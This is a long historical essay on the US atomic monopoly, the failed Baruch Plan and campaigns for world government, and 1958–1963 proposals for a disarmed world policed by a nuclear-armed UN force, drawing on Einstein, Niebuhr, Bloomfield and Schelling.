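An American attack in 1947 would probably have failed because the arsenal was so small, but American leaders may not have wanted to attack even with a larger one. Some Western politicians were tempted to use the bomb as a threat. The International Churchill Society (2024) quotes Winston Churchill saying privately in the summer of 1945 that if Stalin insisted on having his way, "we can just blot out Moscow". Churchill wanted to force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe, a much smaller aim than Russell's, and he lost that summer's election before he could try.

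President Harry Truman seems to have hoped that the bomb would frighten Stalin into keeping the peace. In May 1948, after officials told him that tests of new designs had succeeded, he said that if Stalin could see one explode, "there wouldn't be any question about another war", according to a historical extract in CrimeReads. His government had offered in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

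NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper for Truman, contained the clearest official rejection of preventive war. In passages that Blitz quotes, it said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". It also said that even more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, and that it would then be difficult to create a satisfactory international order. This last point is a direct objection to seeking world government through dominance, since a world authority that began by destroying Soviet cities would have had little legitimacy.

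NSC-68 is not conclusive evidence that morality restrained the United States during its monopoly. It was written after the first Soviet test, when the monopoly had already ended. NSC-68 also estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet leaders give in, which would have made it easier to reject a war on principle.

American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, on 29 August. Anyone who believed the estimate could postpone a decision about preventive war for years. But the mistake cannot fully explain why Truman's government adopted neither Burnham's proposal nor Russell's, because both men had warned publicly that the monopoly would be short.

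The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union through the 1950s but did not try to disarm it by force. The official count of American bombs rose to 299 in 1950, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* puts the peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967. This restraint suggests that more bombs alone would not have led to an attack in the 1940s. The comparison is imperfect because, after the monopoly ended, the Soviet Union could have answered with nuclear weapons of its own, at first mainly against Europe.

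With several hundred bombs in 1947 and aircraft able to deliver them, the United States would have been better able to destroy Soviet industry and perhaps to make an ultimatum succeed, but this would have helped much less with governing the Soviet Union afterwards. Ten more years of monopoly would have given the United States time to build a far larger arsenal, but leaders who knew they had ten years would have felt little pressure to use it. The pressure to act is strongest when a lead is about to end, and in the 1940s the United States was not yet strong enough to act on it. A state with a temporary lead in AI might face the same problem, unless the technology gave it the means to govern its rivals as well as defeat them.

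American restraint in the 1940s is also evidence about only one government. Burnham thought the leaders of a totalitarian state would be freer to launch a preventive attack, because they had less to fear from public opinion. If the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, its small early arsenal would have limited it too, but there would have been much less reason to expect its leaders to hold back.

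## The Baruch Plan and the campaign for world government

The main test of whether states would form a world government by agreement took place in the same years. After Hiroshima, scientists, writers and many other Americans campaigned for such a government. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. That authority would have been much weaker than the government the campaigners wanted, because every state would have kept its army. By 1950 both efforts had failed.

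### How scientists turned fear into a campaign

The first warnings came from scientists who knew about the bomb before the public did. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating over its control. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. After August 1945 the scientists could speak openly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how they formed campaign groups, gave interviews and radio talks, and sent about thirty scientists to lobby in Washington that autumn. In March 1946 they published *One World or None*, a bestselling collection of essays by Bohr, Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. In his essay, Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what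 a similar bomb would do to New York.

Most people who fear a weapon would rather be protected by their own country than by a common authority, so the scientists tried to show that their country could not protect them. They argued that there was no defence against atomic bombs, and that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself because physicists everywhere already knew the basic science. The American, British and Canadian leaders had accepted both points in a joint declaration in November 1945.

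But people who accepted both points could still reject a common authority. They could rely on the threat of retaliation, or conclude, as Burnham and Russell did, that the United States should use its lead while it had one. Many Americans wanted to keep the bomb for as long as possible. In a September 1945 survey that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, about 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. Support for international control fell sharply when newspapers reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had sought atomic information. The scientists kept explaining, with little success, that no single secret existed.

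Answers to other polls depended heavily on the question. In October 1945 only 17% of Americans favoured control of the bomb through the UN Security Council, but 67% wanted the major countries to "get together" and agree never to use it. In August 1946 Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government able to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States; 54% said yes and 24% said no.

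The Gallup result is remarkable because Gallup told respondents that American forces would come under the new government. But it did not tell them who would run that government or what would happen if it outvoted the United States. Many supporters probably imagined a government that would usually agree with them. In a 1947 poll, a majority of Americans thought atomic bombs made war less likely, and a majority were also willing to start an atomic war. Such public opinion could encourage a president to open negotiations, but it gave him little reason to make painful concessions.

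### Einstein's proposals and the Soviet reply

Einstein was the most famous supporter of world government. In The Atlantic in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government together and commit their military strength to it. He feared that it might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. He also expected that without an agreement, war would eventually leave one power dominating all the others. On this view, the world would come under a single authority either way, and it was better to do so by agreement while that was still possible.

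In an open letter to the UN General Assembly in October 1947, Albert Einstein proposed first steps toward a world government. The Assembly would gain authority over the Security Council, and voters would elect the Assembly's delegates directly, so that delegates would not simply take orders from their governments. If the Soviet Union refused to join, he wrote, the other countries should form a partial world government and leave it free to join later.

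Four leading Soviet scientists, among them Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, answered Einstein the next month in a Moscow weekly. They pointed out that their country had fought off foreign armies to keep its independence, and that Einstein was now asking it to give that independence up. They argued that money decided elections in capitalist countries, so a world parliament would serve the large monopolies. They regarded a partial world government without the Soviet Union as an alliance against it.

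Einstein replied early in 1948 that his Soviet critics blamed capitalism for too much. He wrote that they opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it between states, where it was far more dangerous. This is a good answer to anyone who treats sovereignty as sacred, but it does not address who would have controlled the new government. Most UN members in 1947 were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, so a Soviet government that joined would have expected to lose most important votes. To Soviet leaders, a world government formed by agreement therefore looked much like one imposed through American dominance. In 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation at the UN, had predicted that any international body controlling atomic energy would really be American.

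Einstein could have answered that a world constitution would limit what a majority could do, as a federal constitution does. But a constitution protects a minority only if the majority obeys it, and the Soviet Union would already have given up the army it could have used to resist.

### Niebuhr's objection

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a more general objection to the campaign in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that a community must exist before a government can keep order in it, because most people obey the law out of habit, loyalty and a shared sense of justice, and police can deal only with the few who do not. He thought humanity had too little of this in common, and that a constitution could not create it. Niebuhr also denied that fear of the bomb could substitute for these bonds. People had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of no case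 in which they had formed a community because they feared each other.

One reply is that communities have often formed after governments. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out that states grew by uniting warring groups with different cultures and beliefs, and that few people in the 1930s would have predicted a union that included France and Germany. But conquerors created many of those states, which supports Burnham's argument for an empire rather than the case for a voluntary federation. The European countries did unite by consent, but they kept their own armies.

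A second reply is that a world government limited to preventing war would need much less of a community than a national government does, because its members would not have to agree on schools or religion. But it would have to be able to make a great power disarm, and a state is least likely to obey foreigners when its survival could be at stake. Niebuhr's objection therefore remains strongest on security, the one field where such a government would have to act. Yet around 1960, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he and the realist Hans Morgenthau both concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though neither could explain how the United States and the Soviet Union would ever agree to one.

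### Why support fell by 1950

Several American groups merged in 1947 to form the United World Federalists, who wanted to turn the UN into a federation with just enough power to prevent war. They had nearly 50,000 members by 1949. That year more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make such a federation a basic aim of American foreign policy. A Senate subcommittee considered similar motions in 1950, but Congress never adopted the policy.

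*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* dates the movement's decline from the failure of the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946, on the grounds that no state would trust a world government while sovereign states had atomic bombs or could soon build them. This helps explain why governments lost interest, but it fits the public movement less well, since the federalist movement was still growing two years later.

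Distrust of the Soviet Union better explains the campaign's decline. A voluntary federation needed Soviet consent, and each new crisis made that consent harder to imagine. Many of the scientists gave up early. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer was asking an American delegate to withdraw from the atomic negotiations. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Americans were fighting an army that the Soviet Union had equipped. Supporting world government also became risky in a country afraid of communists. The FBI opened an investigation of Einstein in 1950 and eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on him.

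Support for world government did not rise after August 1949, even though the Soviet Union now had the bomb too and the danger from it had grown. The news also made Americans more afraid of the Soviet Union, and people who feared the Soviet Union more than atomic war had reason to want more bombs. The scientists' campaign had depended on people thinking of the weapon as the enemy. The Spectator (1946) had warned, a week after Baruch presented his plan, that keeping the question before the public would take continued work.

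### Why inspection would not be enough

Five consultants to the State Department wrote the most detailed plan for an atomic authority. They were Oppenheimer, three business executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the federal dam and power agency in the Tennessee Valley. They worked for a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, so their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

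In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that international inspections alone would not be enough to enforce a promise by states not to build bombs. Nuclear power and bombs require the same uranium and much the same plants. An inspector who found a large reactor would therefore learn little, because the danger depended on how the government intended to use the material later. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards, and the report cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors.

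Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But the best scientists would not want to spend their careers checking accounts and looking for cheating. The countries they visited would resent large numbers of privileged foreigners questioning their officials and examining their industrial secrets. And as long as each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to the weapon. That suspicion would give even an honest government a motive to start a secret programme.

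The consultants proposed taking all the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that could make material for bombs. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that no country could get ahead of it. States and private companies could run small research reactors, and later some power stations, under licence from the Authority.

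Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. Under a simple ban, a government could claim that its uranium plant was for electricity, and inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The consultants' plan would avoid this by making any uranium plant outside the authority's control illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also attract good scientists, because they would develop a new technology as well as police it. If the authority suspected a hidden plant in a place it had no right to enter, it could ask a body such as the International Court to request access.

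The consultants thought a secret programme would be too large to hide, since it would need everything from mines to bomb factories. The Soviet programme is some evidence against this view, because its success in 1949 surprised American intelligence. But the plan would have put foreign geologists and engineers on Soviet territory, where none were working at the time.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions were mistaken. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of uranium or plutonium, so that it could produce power but could not easily be made to explode. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, which never became a reliable safeguard. Without denaturing, many of the reactors the plan left to states would also have been dangerous, and the authority would have needed to own much more of the industry. Uranium also proved less rare than expected. According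 to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), geologists had found so much of it by the 1950s that controlling every mine was no longer practical.

### What would happen if a state seized a plant

The authority would have had no army, so it could not have used force to stop a government from seizing the plants in that government's territory. The plan tried to make a seizure easy to detect and not very useful. Other states would have learned of it quickly because the plants would have been full of the authority's international staff. The government would then have needed time to make a bomb. In his 1946 speech, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch estimated that this could take 12 months, or much less if the government had prepared in secret.

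The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants and stocks of material among countries in what they called a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs and start making bombs at about the same time. In the 1930s Noel-Baker had wanted to base an international air force in small countries so that no powerful government could seize it. The atomic plan would have put plants in powerful countries as well, and relied on each to deter the others.

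Under this arrangement, if the authority collapsed, countries that had been years away from a bomb might be only months away. A country without any plants could not catch up, and would have to hope that a stronger one would protect it. The early warning would also be useful only if other governments were willing to respond by going to war or building bombs themselves. The plan would have replaced secret arms races with an open one that began only after someone broke the rules. That would still have been a large improvement on what followed, but the plan fell well short of creating a world government that could enforce its own decisions.

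The Baruch Plan might have come closer to world government if the authority had kept the American bombs. The consultants left open whether to destroy them or hand them to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants were probably vague on purpose, since some supporters wanted the bombs scrapped and others wanted the UN to have them to keep order. If the UN had kept them, the plan would have raised the same question as David Davies's police force, because whoever controlled the bombs could have threatened any government on Earth.

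### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he revised the consultants' plan by shifting mining and refining towards private companies and adding punishments.

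Baruch's list of offences included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with its work. He wanted the treaty to fix the penalty for each in advance and to make punishment as quick and certain as possible. He demanded that no Security Council veto should protect a state that broke the treaty. He argued that a warning of a year or less would leave no time for long debates.

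American newspapers mostly welcomed the speech. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates also praised it, but that many privately called the demand about the veto "unrealistic".

Several prominent Americans also thought the demand was pointless. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made similar arguments that a Security Council vote would not stop the Soviet Union if it broke the treaty. Other states would have to threaten war or fight one, which they could do even if the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution.

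The critics were right that the veto would have mattered little if a great power broke the agreement. It could have mattered more in other cases, for example if the Soviet Union had used it to protect a smaller ally from sanctions. But Baruch wanted the power to order punishment and proposed no force to carry it out. His plan required Soviet leaders to accept in advance that a majority they distrusted could lawfully punish them, while giving other states little power to act that they did not already have. Baruch had also told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to give way later.

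### Control first or disarmament first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. States would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. UN committees would then organise the exchange of scientific information and make sure that states kept to the treaty. The table compares the three plans.

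| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | Other states, alone or together | The UN, with no veto to protect violators | Each state, under its own laws |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a late stage, with no date set | Once a system of control is working | Within three months |

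Under the Gromyko Plan, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Under the American plans, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its laboratories while the United States still had its bombs and was possibly making more. Acheson's committee had stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans should be allowed to go on making them for most of the process.

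Each side had good reason to object to the other's order of steps. If an agreement collapsed halfway through under the American plan, the United States would still have its bombs and would also know which Soviet sites to target. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. If an agreement collapsed halfway through under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, while the Soviet Union could have continued a secret programme.

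The usual way to solve such a problem is to divide the exchange into small steps. That was hard here because the two sides were giving up different things. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs, since it would still have had the scientists and the knowledge, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back the secrets it had revealed. Yet any plan that let the Soviet Union hide its sites until the last bomb was gone would have given Americans no assurance. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

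### The votes at the United Nations

On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on the American plan, including Baruch's demand about the veto. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and no plan could work without Soviet cooperation anyway.

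The talks continued for another two years. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in November the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6. These large majorities may have hurt the American case in Moscow, since they confirmed that the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in an authority without a veto. In a statement on the failure to agree, published by the United Nations, the Soviet delegation described the commission's task as preparing both a ban on atomic weapons and international control of atomic energy, within a wider plan to reduce armaments. The commission stopped meeting in 1949.

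### Did either side mean to accept?

Historians have offered several explanations for the plan's failure, and most are compatible. Stalin wanted his own bomb and would not let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. American leaders wanted to keep their lead. Baruch made the terms harsher, and quarrels over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey destroyed what trust there was. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that removing one cause would not have saved the plan.

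The evidence about Stalin is strong, though partly indirect. After Hiroshima he ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb, and he does not seem to have been very frightened by the weapon or the prospect of an arms race. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

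The Americans differed in how sincere they were. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed it could work. Other officials had mixed motives. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy out of the hands of Congress. Some officials expected to gain popularity by negotiating and to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Truman was interested at first, but by the middle of 1946 his administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. Baruch formally presented his plan at about the same time, in June.

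General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, was a member of Acheson's committee and signed its letter recommending the report. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless count him among the opponents of international control, who thought the United States could give up the bomb only under an enforceable ban on war. He said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and he was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium for the United States and its allies. In December 1945 he claimed that they already controlled 97% of the world's output. Someone who believed this had little reason to worry if the negotiations failed. Baruch similarly thought America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams 2005, *The Quick and the Dead*).

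*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* goes further and claims that the people who wrote the plan quietly intended it to fail, so that both countries could go on building bombs. That is unfair to Oppenheimer and his colleagues, and probably too strong even for Baruch. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians think he believed his terms were the most America could safely offer, and that he preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Even if he was sincere, his terms could still have made an agreement almost impossible. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and regretted that the United States had not approached the Soviet leaders directly.

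If Stalin had unexpectedly accepted the American offer, Truman would have had to persuade the Senate to give up the country's most powerful weapon. He might have failed, because most Americans did not want to share even the knowledge of how to make it.

The people who feared the bomb most were scientists, writers and ordinary citizens, who had no power to sign a treaty. American and Soviet leaders had that power, but they feared each other more than the bomb. American leaders expected to stay ahead for years, so they did not feel the danger that was supposed to push them into an agreement. Stalin felt threatened by the United States, and a bomb of his own seemed to offer better protection than an international authority he expected Americans to control.

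Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two countries might have found a fair exchange more easily if they had had equal nuclear and conventional forces, because each could then have given up the same things at the same time. Around 1960, when both had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, their governments proposed plans for complete disarmament.

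## A disarmed world with an armed United Nations: the plans of 1958–1963

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were both building missiles that could reach the other country in about half an hour. Wiesner (1960), an engineer who had worked on American defences for years and soon became President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in his foreword to *Arms Control* that Soviet engineers had matched each American advance. The only visible result, he wrote, was more destructive weapons on both sides. In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed at the UN that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. The United States did not want to look like the obstacle to peace, so it answered with plans of its own.

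In a disarmed world the first country to rearm could dominate the others, so several lawyers, officials and strategists concluded that the UN should be armed when countries disarmed. Unlike the Baruch Plan's authority, the UN would have had an army and perhaps nuclear missiles, which would have made it a world government.

The idea was older than the first atomic explosion. In *Atoms for Police*, Musto (2020) describes a note that James Conant, a senior administrator of the American bomb project, wrote in May 1944. Conant imagined an international commission that would keep a nuclear arsenal in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men to protect it. If a country tried to seize the arsenal, the guards could bomb that country, even if it was Canada or the United States. By October 1945 he was worried about the guards. He wrote to Grenville Clark, a lawyer who campaigned for world government,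 that the bomb was an ideal weapon for an international force, but its holders would be "a small group who might be captured by some ideology or some leader".

In 1956 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, suggested a small nuclear force for the UN, while the existing nuclear powers kept their own arsenals. He conceded that it would be of "no significance" to those powers, so it could have policed only the weaker states. In 1958 Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, secretly proposed a much more ambitious plan, in which all states would disarm down to internal security forces and a World Peace Authority would have "unquestioned military superiority" over them. The Authority would have nuclear weapons, which it might make in its own factories. Eisenhower's officials thought the UN was nowhere near ready for such a plan.

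### Clark and Sohn's constitution

In 1958 Clark published his own answer to Conant's worry, *World Peace Through World Law*, written with Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law. *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, an account by the world federalist group WFM Canada, attributes the plan's reputation for realism to its form, a carefully drafted set of amendments to the UN Charter.

National armed forces would disappear in stages, and a UN Peace Force would become the only army in the world. It would have between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time volunteers, with a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. The Force would not normally hold nuclear weapons. A separate UN nuclear authority would store some, and the General Assembly could release them to the Force only if somebody had used a nuclear weapon or was about to.

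Votes in the Assembly would depend roughly on population, from thirty for each of the four most populous countries down to one for the smallest. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would always have seats on it, but no country would have a veto. Clark and Sohn were asking the Soviet Union to give up its army and its veto on everything, whereas Baruch had asked it to give up the veto only over atomic violations.

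They also took precautions against the capture of the Force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a hostile article that grew out of a study for the American disarmament agency, lists the precautions in their second edition. No country could supply more than 3% of the Force. The twelve most populous countries could not host its bases, and their citizens could not serve in its top command. Sohn later suggested putting the bases on islands such as Malta, Iceland, Zanzibar and Ceylon. He also wanted a committee of five or seven people to command the Force, preferably all from small nations and mostly from countries outside the two Cold War blocs.

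The article objects that these rules would make the world's strongest countries militarily insignificant and its weakest ones significant, and that Clark and Sohn had no evidence that this could work. The objection is partly unfair, because large countries would have had the most votes in the Assembly and permanent seats on the Council, and so a large share in deciding when the Force fought. Clark and Sohn wanted to separate the people who gave the orders from the people who held the weapons, which works only as long as the people with the weapons obey.

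### "Freedom from War" and the agreed principles

Clark and Sohn were private citizens, but in 1961 the American government officially proposed something similar. The State Department's *Freedom From War* called for states to disarm in three stages.

1. The United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their armed forces to 2.1 million people. All states would stop testing nuclear weapons and producing material for them, and the nuclear powers would begin to reduce their missiles and bombers. An International Disarmament Organization would check all this.
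2. States would make further large cuts, including cuts to their stocks of nuclear weapons, and the UN would set up a permanent Peace Force.
3. States would keep only the non-nuclear weapons they needed for internal order, and would supply soldiers to the Peace Force. The Force would grow until "no state would have the military power to challenge" it.

The Disarmament Organization would decide when to move from one stage to the next. The major powers would have permanent seats on its commission. The program left the size of the Peace Force, its commanders and the voting rules for using it to later negotiation, although whether anyone could safely agree to the program depended on them.

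They also deliberately left open whether the Force would have nuclear weapons. Musto found that an earlier draft would have required states to destroy all weapons of mass destruction at the end. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, asked for the phrase to be removed in case the Peace Force needed some of these weapons, and nobody in the government's main disarmament committee objected. The published program would have armed the Force with "agreed types and quantities of armaments".

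The same formula helped the two superpowers to agree on a text. That summer, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin negotiated what became known as the McCloy–Zorin principles. Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent them to the General Assembly on 20 September as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*. Countries would eliminate all weapons of mass destruction and keep only what they needed for internal order. No state was to gain a military advantage at any stage. Inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary", and states would provide soldiers for a UN force equipped with agreed types of weapons.

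On paper, the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors it could not veto, only fifteen years after the deadlock over the Baruch Plan. But the Americans had also wanted inspectors to check the weapons that states kept, as well as those they destroyed. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides reached agreement by dropping the sentence that called for this. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Kennedy to drop it and restate the American demand in a separate letter. They feared that if the United States refused a text the Soviet Union had almost entirely accepted, it would seem to be looking for an excuse. They also wanted officials to explain to the press that disarmament was not "just around the corner".

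The missing sentence mattered more than most of the others, because an inspector who watches a country destroy 900 missiles can't tell whether it started with 900 or 1,000. The Soviet Union had its own reason to refuse, since an inspector who counted its remaining missiles would also learn where they were. The two governments had failed to solve the same problem in 1946.

### The arsenal Bloomfield thought necessary

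Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most candid description of what the American proposal implied. In *A World Effectively Controlled by the United Nations*, a study for the State Department, Bloomfield (1962) wrote that the American position meant world government "by whatever name", then set out what such a government would need.

About 130 states would remain nominally independent. The UN would have a legislature with two chambers, an executive, courts whose jurisdiction states could not refuse, and the power to tax. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and some would stay permanently at nuclear plants, in strategic industries and in parts of national administrations. The UN would recruit 500,000 soldiers as individuals, not in national contingents. It would also have 50 to 100 nuclear missiles, some on mobile land launchers and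 some under the sea, with an average yield of one megaton.

Bloomfield called this nuclear force "marginally significant". Its total explosive power, 50 to 100 megatons, would have been small by Cold War standards, but about 12 to 24 times that of the American stockpile in 1949, by the official count. In a disarmed world, the UN could have used it to destroy any country's largest cities, and no country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

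Without the missiles, the UN would probably have had too few soldiers to control a great power. A country of 200 million with two police officers per thousand people would have 400,000 police, almost as many as the soldiers in Bloomfield's army. The UN could have defeated lightly armed police in a battle, but occupying a country of that size while also guarding the rest of the world would have been much harder.

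Bloomfield admitted that people could not unlearn how to build bombs or grow dangerous viruses, but he assumed that nobody would invent a weapon with which one person or a small group could terrorise the world. He therefore designed his system to control governments, which need large factories and many workers to rearm. It would have been much less useful against a few people in a laboratory.

### What the force would have to do

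A year later Bloomfield edited a symposium on such forces. His *Foreword* (1963) describes American policy as a call for limited world government "without labeling it that", and suggests that the officials who adopted the policy had not fully understood what it implied. The UN had experience only with much weaker forces, which had not shown it how to coerce a great power. It had sent lightly armed soldiers from smaller countries to patrol the Sinai after the Suez crisis, and the larger operation it began in the Congo in 1960 had nearly bankrupted it.

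In the same symposium, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) took up that problem in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*. He warned readers not to expect an ideal strategy, because even the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding one for themselves. He also argued, as *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* reports, that the force would need a strategy unless it was purely ceremonial. Its planners would have to decide its missions in advance and build its organisation around them. Governments would compete to influence these plans, because the plans would affect every country's security.

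A UN force would have to plan for war against its own members, and even discussing such plans would cause trouble. Schelling observed that NATO could not openly acknowledge some of the dangers it faced, or plan for them, because its members found the subject too sensitive. If the UN force put troops in Germany to stop a Soviet invasion, or ships near Florida to stop an American invasion of Cuba, it would show that it suspected the Soviet Union or the United States. If it had no such plans, it might arrive too late.

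The UN force would have to deter invasions, the use of hidden weapons, and rearmament. An invasion would be the easiest to deal with, because everyone could see it and the victim would ask for help. A country that rearmed on its own territory would be much harder to stop. A blockade might work against Britain or Japan, which depended on imports, but the United States and the Soviet Union could feed and fuel themselves for years. Invading them would take more soldiers than the UN had. The UN would be left with nuclear punishment, which would mostly kill people who had no part in the decision to rearm.

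A government thinking about rearmament would have to ask whether the UN would really carry out its nuclear threat. Unlike a national government making such a threat, the UN would have no cities of its own to lose, but its members would, and their representatives would be voting. Delegates might well hesitate to destroy Leningrad or Chicago because a nearby factory had started making tanks. The threat would be less believable for smaller violations, so a patient government could rearm in small steps without ever quite provoking an attack.

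Deciding where to base the force was just as difficult. Schelling suggested the large industrial countries, where its troops would already be close to the important factories and a government could not easily rearm without first dealing with the troops. But that government could also surround the bases, cut off their electricity and arrest the soldiers. Island bases would be safer from seizure but much further from the countries the force needed to watch. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* prefers Schelling's idea, on the grounds that the world's only army could not be kept at the edge of world affairs.

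A hostile government could also disable the force by refusing to supply it, since Malta and Zanzibar do not make missiles. Some early readers of the 1965 article had suggested that states keep their military factories and patents but use them only on the UN's behalf. The article rejects this because the force would not be supreme if any state could cripple it by withholding parts. On that reasoning the UN would need its own factories, as Sandys had thought. The force would then be harder to disable, both for a government rearming for conquest and for one resisting a tyranny.

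### A hidden bomb

Arthur Dean, who represented the United States at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962, gave the best argument for a nuclear-armed UN force. He asked what would happen if the world destroyed its nuclear weapons but "some wholly irresponsible force" secretly kept some or built new ones. Without nuclear weapons, he said, the UN would "keep the mice in their cages while the lions went roaming freely". The British delegation supported him. India wanted the UN to have only light arms, and the Soviet Union opposed giving it nuclear weapons under any circumstances.

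An invented example, using the rules in the American program and Bloomfield's arsenal, illustrates his case. Suppose disarmament is complete and inspectors are comparing the old records of a great power's plutonium plants with the bombs it has destroyed. Enough plutonium for 20 bombs is missing. The government blames bad bookkeeping, which is plausible because a large nuclear industry never accounts for every kilogram. Small errors would matter a great deal. If a country with 31,000 warheads, about the American peak, had kept back only 1%, it would have about 310, three times the largest arsenal Bloomfield proposed for the UN.

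The inspectors have a right to go anywhere, but they have to know where to look. Suppose they suspect a country that has a permanent seat on the Disarmament Organization's commission. Its government admits them to two sites and delays them at a third, citing safety. The organization's administrator reports this to the commission. The matter then goes to the UN, where the country may have a veto, since the American program did not settle this. By then weeks have passed, and the government has had time to move whatever it was hiding.

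Suppose the UN does vote to act. The government announces that it has 20 bombs, that it kept them because it does not trust the Peace Force, and that it will use them only if attacked. Under Clark and Sohn's rules, the Force might not be allowed to take its nuclear weapons out of storage, because nobody has used a bomb and the government says it will not strike first. Under Bloomfield's model, the missiles are ready, and the commanders can try to destroy the hidden bombs. If they have a 90% chance of finding and destroying each bomb, independently of the others, their chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average two bombs would survive, and the government could use them on the cities of countries that had voted for the attack.

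The UN could instead threaten the government's own cities, or it could impose sanctions and let the government keep the bombs. Most delegates would probably choose sanctions. If the government later dropped a bomb on a neighbour, the UN's threat to retaliate would be far more believable. Dean's argument therefore holds if a country uses a hidden bomb, but is much weaker if the country only possesses one. Once one country had managed to keep its bombs, others would have good reason to build their own. The world could end up with several nuclear powers again, including the UN.

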